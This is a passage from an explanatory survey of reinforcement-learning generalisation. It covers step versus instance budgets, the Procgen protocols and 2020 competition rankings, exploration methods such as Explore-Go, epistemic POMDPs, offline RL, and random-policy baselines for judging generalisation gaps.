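Wang and colleagues get around this with the *reparameterisation trick*, which separates the randomness of an episode from the behaviour of the agent. Before the episode starts, one draws all the random numbers it will need, ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T. The starting state is then a fixed function of ξ₀, and each later state is a fixed function of the previous state, the action and the next random number:

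s₀ = I(ξ₀), sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ), ξₜ)

Once an episode's random numbers are known, the policy π determines the whole episode and its return. No policy can affect the distribution of these numbers, so each list of them can serve as an example and the policy as the predictor. In a simulator, a seed fixes the list.

In their bound, n is the number of training episodes with independent random numbers. If an agent plays 25,600 episodes from the same seed, it has still sampled the environment's randomness only once. (PPO also chooses its actions at random, but one can average over those choices for each seed.) So n corresponds to the number of training seeds, which Zhang and colleagues cap.

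Wang and colleagues' simulation illustrates the difference. They drew the random numbers for 128 training episodes and 128 test episodes, then trained policies on the training set for 1,024 passes. Training therefore used about 131,000 simulated episodes, but n remained 128. With the same n and number of passes, the average gap between training and test returns was 0.204 for policies with 65,600 parameters and 0.418 for policies with 1.1 million. The theory predicts a larger gap for larger networks, but its bound grows fourfold over this range, while the measured gap roughly doubled.

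The full bound adds terms for external error, which comes from a change in the environment. One term covers changes in the starting states and the other covers changes in the dynamics, and neither contains n. More training seeds can reduce the intrinsic error, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to reduce the external error. This fits the Thrower results, where extra seeds did not reduce the loss from wider starting states.

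In the simulation, changing the dynamics affected the generalisation gap far more than changing the starting states. The gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when the start was shifted by amounts from 1 to 1,000, but shifts of the same sizes in the dynamics produced gaps from 11 to 73,300. A changed start introduces an error once per episode, whereas changed dynamics introduce one at every step, and these errors accumulate. Wang and colleagues say that their bound is larger for changed dynamics than for changed starting states whenever small differences between states grow from step to step. Their formulas support this only if the differences less than double at each step. If they grow faster, the error at the start outweighs the later ones because it has the most time to grow.

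The theory applies only to problems where a small change in state or action leads to a small change in what follows. This excludes a platform game where a slightly shorter jump ends in a pit. The theory also covers only on-policy methods, which learn from episodes played by the current policy, so it applies to PPO but not to deep Q-networks. The bound is far too loose to predict a gap. Up to constants, it contains the square root of the number of parameters divided by n, which is about 23 for the smallest network in the simulation. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to agents that act from images and encounter visual distractors only during testing.

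Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) reach the same conclusion about sample size for game levels in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They define an instance as a function that maps each sequence of actions to fixed observations and rewards, like a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. More training on one instance lets the agent explore more branches, but it doesn't add another tree. They treat instances as the equivalent of labelled examples, and their bounds on the generalisation gap depend on the number of instances.

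They also prove that the policy with the highest return on a finite set of instances may do worse on the whole task than a policy that doesn't try to recognise which instance it is in. Training for unlimited steps on the same levels therefore might not close the gap. An agent that optimises perfectly could end up with a larger gap than one that stops early.

### Two budgets and what they cost

An experimenter thus sets both a *step budget*, the number of environment steps allowed during training, and an *instance budget*, the number of distinct instances. Kirk and colleagues use the term *context efficiency* for how well a method does with few instances, by analogy with sample efficiency. They suggest measuring it by the number of contexts a method needs to reach a given level of generalisation, the counterpart of time to threshold in transfer learning.

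The term has another meaning in *CORE* (2026), which compares ways of improving a language model's reasoning. There, "context efficiency" means the amount of text a method adds to the model's input, and "sample efficiency" means performance with few training problems. The experiment does, at least roughly, control both the number of training problems and the total number of attempts. The methods get 5, 10 or 100 training problems and 2,050, 2,100 or 3,000 attempts respectively, or about 410, 210 and 30 attempts per problem. The paper's own method usually comes first on held-out problems, but another method overtakes it on logic puzzles with 100 training problems. A comparison using only one number of training problems would not have shown this change.

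Kirk and colleagues ask whether there is an optimal trade-off between steps and contexts when the two have different costs. As an invented example, suppose a policy reaches the same test score after 50 million steps in 100 contexts or after 10 million steps in 1,000 contexts. In a game, new levels are free, so the second plan costs a fifth as much. On a robot that needs a specially furnished room for each context, at $1,000 a room and $500 per million steps, the first plan costs $125,000 and the second just over $1 million. The robot's owner could not identify the cheaper plan from the method's sample complexity alone.

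Many experiments don't set the number of training steps and the number of levels separately, because the agent gets a new level in every episode. The learning curve then shows the agent's score on new levels after a given number of steps, which is useful, but steps and levels increase together. In CoinRun, where an episode lasts about 100 steps, an agent has played roughly 10,000 levels after a million steps and 100,000 after ten million. If its score rises slowly, it may need more levels or more practice on levels like those it has already played. These experiments also can't measure a gap between training and test scores, because every training level is new to the agent when it plays it.

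Two agents with the same step budget may train on different numbers of levels, because an agent that dies early in each level starts new ones more often than one that survives. Kirk and colleagues write that training on all but a few held-out levels is only a weak test of generalisation, since it mainly rewards better optimisation. They still recommend it as the standard protocol for all reinforcement learning, because the usual alternative is to test an agent in the same environment it trained in.

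### Procgen's two protocols

Cobbe and colleagues designed Procgen to measure both sample efficiency and generalisation, with a protocol for each:

| | Sample efficiency | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels, hard games | Full distribution | 500 |
| Training levels, easy games | Full distribution | 200 |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
| Training steps, hard games | 200 million | No explicit limit, 200 million in practice |

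Measuring generalisation apart from sample complexity requires leaving the length of training open. The generalisation protocol does this, but the published experiments stop at 200 million steps under both the generalisation and sample-complexity protocols. Cobbe and colleagues call that number arbitrary; it follows the custom for Atari games. Training for that many steps takes about 24 hours per game on one graphics processor. For the easy games they recommend 25 million steps, which take about three hours.

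With equal step budgets, the two protocols differ only in the number of training levels. A method that learns faster can therefore score higher on both without generalising better from a given set of levels. Cobbe and colleagues compared networks of four sizes and found that larger ones did better on both measures. Larger networks may learn more general policies, or they may make more progress in training within 200 million steps. Training scores on the 500 levels help distinguish these explanations. Faster learning alone would be an unlikely explanation if the larger network had a higher test score but the same training score, though it would remain possible if both scores rose.

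Some comparisons cover only one of the protocols. Cobbe and colleagues compared PPO with Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, on the full distribution of levels and found PPO much more consistent across games. Both methods had an unlimited supply of training levels, so the result doesn't show which would do better on new levels after training on 500.

### Two rankings of the same ten teams

If sample efficiency and generalisation always went together, a benchmark would hardly need to measure both. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports some evidence on whether they do, from a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS conference. Participants submitted training code, and the organisers ran it on the 16 Procgen games and four new ones that participants could not access. Ten teams reached the final evaluation,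 which had two tracks. In the generalisation track, agents trained on 200 levels of each game and then played 1,000 randomly sampled ones. The sample-efficiency track put no limit on the number of training levels. Both tracks allowed 8 million steps per game.

The score for each game was (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R is the average return and the other two numbers are approximate limits for that game. The final score was the average over all 20 games:

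| Team | Generalisation (rank) | Sample efficiency (rank) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 (1) | 0.768 (1) | 0.16 |
| MSRL | 0.529 (2) | 0.670 (7) | 0.14 |
| Alpha | 0.519 (3) | 0.707 (4) | 0.19 |
| ttom | 0.494 (4) | 0.639 (9) | 0.14 |
| Gamma | 0.490 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.23 |
| zero | 0.470 (6) | 0.643 (8) | 0.17 |
| Xiaocheng Tang | 0.452 (7) | 0.692 (5) | 0.24 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 (8) | 0.734 (2) | 0.29 |
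| Paseul | 0.396 (9) | 0.585 (10) | 0.19 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 (10) | 0.692 (6) | 0.32 |

The same team won both tracks, but the order below it changed considerably. MSRL came second in generalisation and seventh in sample efficiency, while Joao Schapke came eighth in generalisation and second in sample efficiency. The contrast is clearest between MSRL and three_thirds, which led MSRL by 0.02 with unlimited levels but trailed it by 0.16 with 200 levels.

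A rank correlation puts a number on the agreement. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. One squares the difference between each team's two ranks and adds up the squares, which gives 116 here, and then computes

1 − 6 × 116 / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.30

Without the winning team, the correlation is only 0.03. The correlation between the scores themselves is stronger, at about 0.51.

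With only ten teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.8, so the competition doesn't establish that the two abilities are unrelated. All ten finalists had done well in an earlier round with 200 training levels, and correlations tend to look weaker within a group selected for being good. The organisers' PPO baseline came last in both tracks, and including it raises the rank correlation to 0.47.

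The competition let teams submit different code to each track, so the two scores in a row may not belong to the same method. Some of the disagreement between the tracks could come from teams tuning one entry for few levels and another for many.

The final score was also the best of three trials, which favours methods with erratic results. If scores from repeated trials are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of three is on average 0.017 above the mean. That is larger than the gaps between several pairs of neighbouring teams. In the sample-efficiency track, for example, Xiaocheng Tang finished ahead of three_thirds by 0.0002.

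The third rule matters most to the argument for measuring the two separately. The generalisation track kept the limit of 8 million steps, for what Mohanty and colleagues call operational reasons, and gave each training run two hours on one graphics processor. Eight million steps is less than a third of what Cobbe and colleagues recommend even for the easy games. A team could do badly on new levels either because its agent had memorised the 200 training levels or because it had not yet learned to play them. Mohanty and colleagues suggest the second explanation for some failed techniques, such as giving the network additional things to predict. These techniques slowed training so much that the models may have been undertrained.

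Because both tracks rewarded fast learning, this rule should have made the two rankings more alike. They still differed substantially, which is some evidence that a limited supply of levels tests something other than speed of learning. The drop in each team's score also supports this. The last column of the table roughly measures how much the 200-level limit lowered each team's score, with values from 0.14 to 0.32. These values are not within-task gaps, because the two scores being compared come from agents that trained separately.

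The teams' entries differed in too many ways for the competition to isolate the effect of any one difference. Joao Schapke and three_thirds, who lost the most, both used methods that store past experience and train on it repeatedly, which might encourage memorisation when there are few levels. But zero also used a method of this kind and ranked higher in generalisation than in sample efficiency. MSRL lost the least, using ordinary PPO with a penalty on large weights and careful tuning.

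### Varying both budgets

Each Procgen protocol, and each track of the competition, gives the score at one combination of steps and levels. A fuller design trains agents at several instance budgets and tests them at several points during training. In this invented table, each cell contains the success rate on the training instances, followed by the success rate on new instances of the same task:

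| Training instances | 5 million steps | 20 million steps | 80 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 / 45 | 95 / 50 | 99 / 47 |
| 1,000 | 55 / 50 | 85 / 70 | 97 / 75 |
| 10,000 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 73 | 93 / 90 |
| New instance every episode | 50 / 50 | 74 / 74 | 92 / 92 |

The agents trained on 100 instances have almost nothing left to learn from them after 20 million steps. Another 60 million steps raise the training score by four points and lower the test score by three, so these agents need more instances.

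After 5 million steps, by contrast, going from 1,000 instances to an unlimited supply doesn't improve the test score, because the agents haven't yet learned to use the instances they have. The gap of zero with 10,000 instances doesn't indicate good generalisation, since the agents fail half the time even in training. An experimenter who tested only at this point would conclude that the number of instances hardly matters, but after 80 million steps, going from 100 instances to 10,000 raises the test score by 43 points.

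The table also helps to compare methods. Suppose a second method learns exactly the same policies as the first in a quarter of the steps. The two methods generalise equally well, because with 1,000 instances the second scores 85 / 70 after 5 million steps and the first reaches the same scores after 20 million. But if both are compared at 5 million steps, when the first scores 55 / 50, the second appears to generalise better by test score, which is 20 points higher, and worse by the gap, which is 15 points instead of 5. We can avoid this mistake by comparing the methods' test scores at equal training scores on the same instances, or after both have stopped improving. A method that generalises better from 1,000 instances would have a higher test score at the same training score, for example 85 / 78.

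Such a table shows both kinds of efficiency. To reach 90 percent on new instances, the first method needs between 20 and 80 million steps if the supply of training instances is unlimited, and between 1,000 and 10,000 training instances if it can train for 80 million steps. Each figure depends on the budget for the other resource, so that budget should be reported with it.

The design needs fewer training runs than it has cells, because one long run supplies a whole row if the experimenter saves the policy along the way. This works as long as the training settings don't depend on the planned length. A learning rate that falls to zero at 80 million steps will still be high at 5 million, so the policy saved there may be worse than one from a run planned to end at that point. Each row requires its own run, repeated with freshly drawn instances. By Cobbe and colleagues' estimates, four instance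 budgets with three repetitions in each of the 16 Procgen games would take about 4,600 hours on a graphics processor at the hard setting, and about 580 at the easy one.

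## What still ties generalisation to how the agent collects data?

An experimenter can choose the step budget and the instance budget separately, but together they determine how much practice the agent gets on each instance. In 200 million steps, an agent training on 500 levels averages 400,000 steps per level, while one training on 100,000 levels averages 2,000. With 100-step episodes, that is 4,000 attempts at each level in the small set and 20 in the large one. Going from 500 to 100,000 levels at a fixed step budget therefore increases variety but also cuts practice per level by a factor of 200, and the change in test score reflects both effects.

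Keeping practice per level constant would not isolate the effect of variety either. At 400,000 steps per level, 100,000 levels would take 40 billion steps, or about 200 days per game at the speed Cobbe and colleagues report for one graphics processor. The agent would also make 200 times as many updates to its policy. The total number of steps equals the number of instances times the average number of steps in each, so changing one of these quantities changes at least one of the others.

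The lost practice matters less when skills carry over between levels. If nothing learned in one level helped in another, the agent would have only 2,000 steps of practice for each. It would get 200 million steps of practice at the same game, however many levels there were, if the levels differed only in irrelevant details. Skills evidently carry over in many Procgen games, where training scores rise with the number of levels. But the Super Mario agent rewarded for killing enemies won fewer test levels after training on 50,000 levels than on 10,000, perhaps because it had too little practice on each.

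### Where the agent spends its steps

Which parts of an instance the agent visits depends on exploration, meaning how often and in what way it tries actions other than the one it currently rates best. Neither budget determines this. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) demonstrates the effect on a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner, four moves away. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal.

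They compared two kinds of agent, both of which use Q-learning with a table that stores a separate value for each action in each square. One kind explores by the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest stored value. The other kind picks the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c × √( log t / N(s, a) )

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, and c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried actions.

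Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε and ten of c, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each. Both kinds of agent quickly learned the best route in training. From the new start, agents with the bonus reliably found the best route, while ε-greedy agents did far worse and varied widely between runs, even at their best setting of ε = 0.9. All the agents trained on one instance for the same number of episodes, but not necessarily the same number of steps, because agents that wander have longer episodes.

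As in Witty and colleagues' grid, an agent that learns with a table cannot generalise between squares, so the successful agents had practised in more of the grid, including the part where the test began. The experiment shows that wider coverage during training can raise a test score, but it does not show how an agent would handle situations it could never have practised.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result through sample complexity. They use a bound from earlier work on the number of steps Q-learning needs to estimate every value accurately. The bound's main term is inversely proportional to the share of steps the exploring policy spends on its least visited state-action pair, so if better exploration raises that share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the term falls by a factor of 100. An agent can master the route from its usual start long before its values are accurate elsewhere. On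 this account, better exploration both reduces the number of steps needed to learn the whole environment and improves performance from new starts.

They then built EDE, a deep Q-network for Procgen that explores where it is uncertain. It trains several output layers on different samples of the data and steers the agent towards actions for which these layers' outputs differ. After 25 million steps on the easy games, EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it extends. But more exploration was not enough by itself. Two methods that didn't separate uncertainty due to limited data from unavoidable randomness in the returns did worse than an ordinary deep Q-network.

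Some of EDE's advantage may come from faster learning. Jiang and colleagues define better generalisation as a higher test return after the same number of interactions with the training environments, so a method that learns the same policies in fewer steps counts as generalising better. This definition suits someone who wants the best policy after a fixed number of steps, but it loses the distinction Zhang and colleagues wanted to draw. The problem is clearest in Jiang and colleagues' results on Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. EDE scored 11.7 percent after a million steps and Rainbow 4.3 percent, but because the supply of training worlds is unlimited, the gap mainly reflects how efficiently each method learns.

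### Equal budgets and equal training scores

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) provides a cleaner test. It trains deep Q-network agents to find a goal in a small grid of four rooms. Every agent trained from the same 40 starts for 500,000 steps and stored all its experience for reuse. Only the exploration schedule differed. Of the five schedules, the shortest lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 over the first 50,000 steps, and the longest did so over all 500,000.

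The agents were tested on two sets of 40 new starts. In one set, the agent started in a familiar layout, at a different position that it could have reached during training. The other set also changed the doorways to a layout that never occurred in training, so the agent could not have reached these starts. Across 100 runs per schedule, longer exploration hardly affected the training return but raised the return on both test sets.

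This is strong evidence that exploration affects generalisation separately from either budget, because the agents had equal numbers of steps and starts and nearly equal training scores. The gain with new doorways also can't come from practice in the test states. To find the source of the gain, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the early layers of the trained networks and retrained the rest only on states along good routes. The networks recovered their earlier test performance, including the advantage of longer exploration. The wider data had evidently produced more general features in the early layers, an effect that could not occur in Jiang and colleagues' table, which has no layers.

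Training for longer can undo some of this benefit. When training continued to a million steps but exploration still ended at 500,000, test scores started to fall once exploration stopped, as the agent's usual routes made up a growing share of the stored data. Agents that sampled evenly from all distinct stored state-action pairs kept improving. The effect of extra steps on generalisation therefore depends on the data they add and how the agent reuses it.

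*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, explains how exploring familiar instances could help in unfamiliar ones. In its example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross. Each of the four training instances has its own starting arm and background colour. On the shortest routes, the colour alone predicts the right move, so an agent can succeed by learning a rule such as "on blue, go left". A PPO agent learned all four instances perfectly but failed on a new colour. An agent that also practises from the other arms encounters every colour with every correct move, so the colour no longer predicts the right move.

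Their method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps and treats wherever the agent ends up as the start. The agent learns only from the steps after that. In the four-room grid, with 200 training instances and 200 unreachable test instances, this raised test returns for both a deep Q-network and PPO. Every method had the same total number of steps, including Explore-Go's exploratory ones. Explore-Go learned more slowly, and with PPO it also had a lower training return, but it generalised better, which supports measuring sample efficiency and generalisation separately.

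Visiting more states did not always help. A method that explored throughout training covered more combinations of state and action than Explore-Go but did worse on the test instances. Weltevrede and colleagues think inaccurate value estimates explain this. A Q-network learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. If the agent reaches a state but never learns how much reward it could earn from there, that estimate may be wrong, and the network is still trained to match it. Explore-Go's agent tries to solve the instance from every state it reaches by exploring, so its estimates improve. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not fully isolate this trade-off between coverage and accuracy, and most of their tasks involve reaching a goal.

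Explore-Go also complicates the instance budget. The experimenter still supplies 200 instances, but the agent creates many additional starting states from them, so the variety in the training data depends on the agent as well as on the cap on seeds.

### Not knowing which instance this is

Even if an agent explores its training instances completely, a small number of them may not determine what it should do in a new one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95 percent of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it then misreads more than 5 percent of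 new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

The map contains everything the robot needs, so one policy is optimal in every zoo, as Irpan and Song's principle requires. But the robot can't reliably learn that policy from a few maps. Its situation resembles a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent observes only part of the state. Here the missing part is how to interpret the map, and Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an *epistemic POMDP*.

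To define it, let D be everything the agent could have learned from its training instances. Many versions of the full environment M agree with D but differ in what happens elsewhere. In the example, they agree on the training maps and disagree about how to read new ones. Given a prior belief about which versions are likely, D leads to an updated belief, P(M | D). Each episode of the epistemic POMDP draws a version M from this distribution without revealing which one. If the prior is right, a policy's expected test return is

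E over M ~ P(M | D) of [return of π in M]

The best policy for this problem may take actions that are not optimal in any single version. A robot that doesn't know which version it faces, and is likely to guess wrong, does best to look through the windows. If it knew the version, it would know how to read the map, and looking would never be the best choice.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows, loses one point for each wrong guess, and continues until it is right. Their deep Q-network gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, it kept guessing wrong forever. Zhang and colleagues' image-guessing agents probably failed in the same way. An agent that switched to random guessing after its first mistake had the same training score as the Q-network and did better on new pictures.

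Suppose the agent thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. Its best policy is to guess "shirt" and, if that is wrong, "coat", for an average of 0.2 wrong guesses. This policy is adaptive and needs a memory of the first guess. Without memory, the agent has to use the same probabilities at every step. If it guesses label y with probability π(y), it makes an average of 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses when y is correct, so it should minimise

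Σ over y of p(y) × (1/π(y) − 1)

The solution makes π(y) proportional to the square root of p(y). The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the agent should guess "shirt" two-thirds of the time and "coat" one-third, which gives an average of 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that always guesses "shirt" would do well on most pictures, but its failures on the rest would raise its average to 20 wrong guesses if episodes stopped after 100.

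How random the policy should be depends on how unsure the agent is, which depends on the instance budget. More steps in the same instances can make the policy more certain without better evidence to justify it. On Procgen's Maze with only 50 training levels, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of its initial random policy. The PPO agents already received a bonus for keeping their actions varied, but such a bonus doesn't distinguish familiar mazes from unfamiliar ones.

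Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on different random samples of the training levels, penalising each for differing from a combined policy. The combined policy keeps any action that at least one of the four is likely to take, so it becomes more random where they differ. With 200 training levels, it beat PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish. With 50 levels of Maze, its test return did not collapse the way PPO's had.

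### Learning from another agent's data

Offline training removes the agent's control over its data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) recorded a million steps of play by expert PPO agents in 200 levels of each Procgen game. They trained several offline methods on the recordings and tested them on 100 new levels. All scored below PPO on both the training and the test levels. The best was behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the recorded actions without estimating returns.

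Behavioural cloning also beat offline reinforcement learning when half the data came from a PPO agent only half as good as the expert. This is surprising, because offline reinforcement learning is supposed to improve on imperfect data. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level, it did match or beat cloning in most games, so a benchmark with one fixed level would have ranked the methods differently.

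The comparison with PPO is an unfair test of what an agent gains by collecting its own data, because the PPO experts trained for 25 million steps, while the offline methods got a million steps of data recorded from the finished experts. These recordings also contain few of the mistakes the experts made while learning, so they include few examples of how to recover from one. Some of the offline methods' disadvantage may come from the amount and selection of the data, and some from the methods themselves.

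The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* also gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble when a policy learns from recordings labelled with the best action. Even if the policy has only a small probability of error at each step, one mistake can take it into states absent from the recordings, where it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The bound on total error therefore grows with the square of the episode length. If the training data comes from the policy's own states, the bound grows only in proportion to the length.

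Mediratta and colleagues also varied the amount of data and the number of levels separately. Increasing the data from 1 million to 10 million recorded steps in the same 200 levels raised scores only slightly and left the gap between training and test scores almost unchanged. Spreading 1 million steps over as many as 100,000 levels substantially improved test scores. Training scores stayed about the same, even though the average data per level fell from 5,000 steps to 10. At least for copying an expert, adding levels improved generalisation far more than adding data per level.

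However, the researchers trained new PPO experts on each set of levels, and experts trained on more levels probably learned more general ways of playing, so the better test scores may come partly from better experts. The largest sets may also contain less variety than their size suggests. A million steps amount to roughly 10,000 episodes in a game like CoinRun, so if the recordings consist of whole episodes, they leave out at least nine-tenths of the 100,000 levels.

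Better coverage helps offline agents too. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trace many failures to states that the data doesn't cover, and report that suboptimal data with wide coverage can work well. Wang et al. (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that suitably designed offline methods can find near-optimal policies for new environments. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports better results than standard offline methods on held-out levels of seven Procgen games, with three runs per game. Its agents train in episodes generated by a model learned from the recordings, which gives them something closer to online experience without any new steps in the game.

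Recorded data can also affect generalisation through the values an agent learns from it. Many offline methods are pessimistic, meaning that they deliberately underestimate the value of actions the data doesn't cover. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) trained networks to reproduce pessimistic values for a simulated arm mounted at four points around a circle, then tested them with the arm at other points. The test score was 0.99 out of about 1 when the values were equally pessimistic at all four points, but 0.68 when the pattern of pessimism differed between them. The training score was 1.0 in both cases, and the largest underestimate was the same. Uneven coverage in a dataset could produce such differences in pessimism.

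They also trained IQL, a common offline method, on expert recordings from only one of the four points. It scored 0.49 in the test. Adding copies of the data rotated by 90 degrees raised this to 0.94, and penalising the network for treating rotated copies differently raised it to 0.98. With poor recordings instead, the scores were 0.32, 0.61 and 0.85. The rotated copies added variety without any new data being collected, but only because the experimenters already knew that rotation doesn't change the task. These results all come from one simple environment.

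### What the two budgets can control

Capping the number of training instances is sound experimental control because it keeps an agent from seeing more instances merely by training longer, and it leaves unseen instances for testing. The offline experiments with 10 million steps and 100,000 levels also indicate that extra steps and extra instances have different effects, so an experimenter who varied only one could not predict the effect of the other.

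A method's speed of learning and its ability to generalise share some causes. A better exploration strategy can improve both, as in Jiang and colleagues' grid, or improve generalisation while slowing learning, as in Explore-Go. The effects of the two budgets also depend on each other, so further training may help an agent with thousands of mazes and harm one with 50.

Comparing test scores at equal training scores can therefore show that one method generalises better without showing why. Even with the same budgets and training score, one online agent may have learned from a wider range of states than another. To separate the causes, an experimenter could record the data each agent collects and train both methods offline on both recordings. If both methods score better on the test with the same recording, the cause is data collection, whereas if one method scores better with both recordings,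 the cause is how that method uses the data. For on-policy methods such as PPO, the experimenter could instead vary the exploration settings while holding the steps, instances and learning method fixed, and measure how much of the reachable state space each agent visits.

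## What can a gap between training and test scores hide?

An excellent policy and a useless one can both have a gap of zero. A policy that picks its actions at random has learned nothing from the training levels, so it should score about the same on new levels as on those. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues object to using the gap as the only measure of generalisation.

The gap can also mislead if the training and test instances differ in difficulty or reward scale. Suppose an agent collects 80 percent of the coins in every level it plays, at one point per coin. If the training levels contain ten coins and the test levels five, it averages 8 in training and 4 in the test, so the gap is 4 even though the agent has lost no skill. Unusually easy test levels have the opposite effect and can hide a real loss. Drawing both sets from one distribution makes them equal on average, but two sets of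 a hundred levels can still differ.

Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods mainly by test performance and using the gap as a supplement. The gap can break ties between methods with similar test scores, and it matters to people who care more about knowing how well an agent will perform than about a high average score. For example, one method might score 95 in training and 70 on new levels, while another scores 68 and 65. The first is better on new levels. But benchmarks often differ a lot from the situations where people will use the agent, and someone who has only training scores to go by may prefer the second method because its training score was closer to its score on new levels.

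### A random policy as the reference point

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Abhisek Keshari proposes solving part of the problem by measuring a random policy's score on both the training and held-out levels, which takes little compute. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, with three runs for each of two networks. Each final policy played three random draws from the training levels and three from 100 held-out levels, with 128 episodes per draw. A policy that chose uniformly at random among the 15 actions played the same draws under the same evaluation code.

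The table gives average returns on held-out levels, along with the gap when the policies sampled their actions:

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action | Gap, sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
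| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

Agents can have almost no gap and still play poorly. On CoinRun, they solve about 57 percent of both training and new levels, while random play solves about a third. A gap can also grow while an agent improves. Keshari trained additional agents on StarPilot for 25 million steps, and the gap rose from −0.23 to 2.11 while held-out return rose from 18.35 to 27.87. Choosing the agents with the smaller gap would have meant choosing the much weaker ones.

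Heist gives either 10 points or nothing, so returns convert into success rates. After 8 million steps, the agents solved about 29 percent of new levels and the random policy about 32 percent, a difference well within the noise. The agents that trained for 25 million steps had a training return of 6.94, far above the training floor of 3.54, but their held-out return was 3.00 against a floor of 3.15. There is no sign that what the agents learned in training helped them on new levels, although a success rate of 30 percent would look like partial generalisation without the floor for comparison.

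The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the agents received about 381 updates instead of 1,953, each based on 16 times as much data. The extra steps may therefore not be the only cause of the higher training return. The comparison of each policy with its own floor does not depend on what caused the change.

Since the floor can differ between the two sets of levels, one can subtract it from both scores:

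corrected gap = (T − F on training levels) − (H − F on held-out levels)

For the longer Heist runs, this correction gives 3.40 − (−0.15) = 3.55, compared with an uncorrected gap of 3.94. The difference of 0.39 is the random policy's own gap, which may be due to chance. Each floor has a standard error of 0.24, so the standard error of their difference is about 0.34. The correction also accounts only for differences in how well random play scores, and two sets of levels can be equally hard for a random policy but not for a skilled one.

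An agent can beat random play without being competent. On Dodgeball, the agents scored 1.09, clearly above the 0.47 for random play but below the 1.5 for an agent trained with the screen hidden. Cobbe and colleagues use the hidden-screen score as the game's lower limit. For CoinRun, that limit is 5, not far below the agents' 5.72.

### Sampling an action or taking the most probable one

Whether a PPO policy samples its actions or always takes the most probable one can determine the result. On Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one, against a floor of 1.17. In all six runs, the score was above the floor with sampling and below it without.

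Always taking a policy's most probable action can work worse than sampling from its probabilities. If a policy gives "left" a probability of 0.21 and "up" 0.20, an agent that takes the most probable action always goes left, even though the two are almost equally likely. If that leads into a wall, the agent stays there for the rest of the episode, whereas a sampling agent soon tries something else. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but does not isolate its effect.

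Another possible explanation is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three actions move left and three move right. If a policy gives each left action a probability of 0.15 and "up" 0.20, the total probability of moving left is 0.45, but the most probable single action is "up". Keshari tested this explanation by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. This changed the choice on 38 percent of steps in Miner, but the return was still below the floor, at 0.47. Duplicated actions are therefore an unlikely explanation, although the method for identifying them was imperfect.

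No correction converts scores between the two rules, sampling actions and taking the most probable one. Taking the most probable action improved the return in every FruitBot run and in five of six BossFight runs. The gap also depends on the rule. In Heist after 8 million steps, it was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with the most probable action. The smaller gap is not evidence of a better result, because both scores behind it, 1.16 and 0.45, are below the floor.

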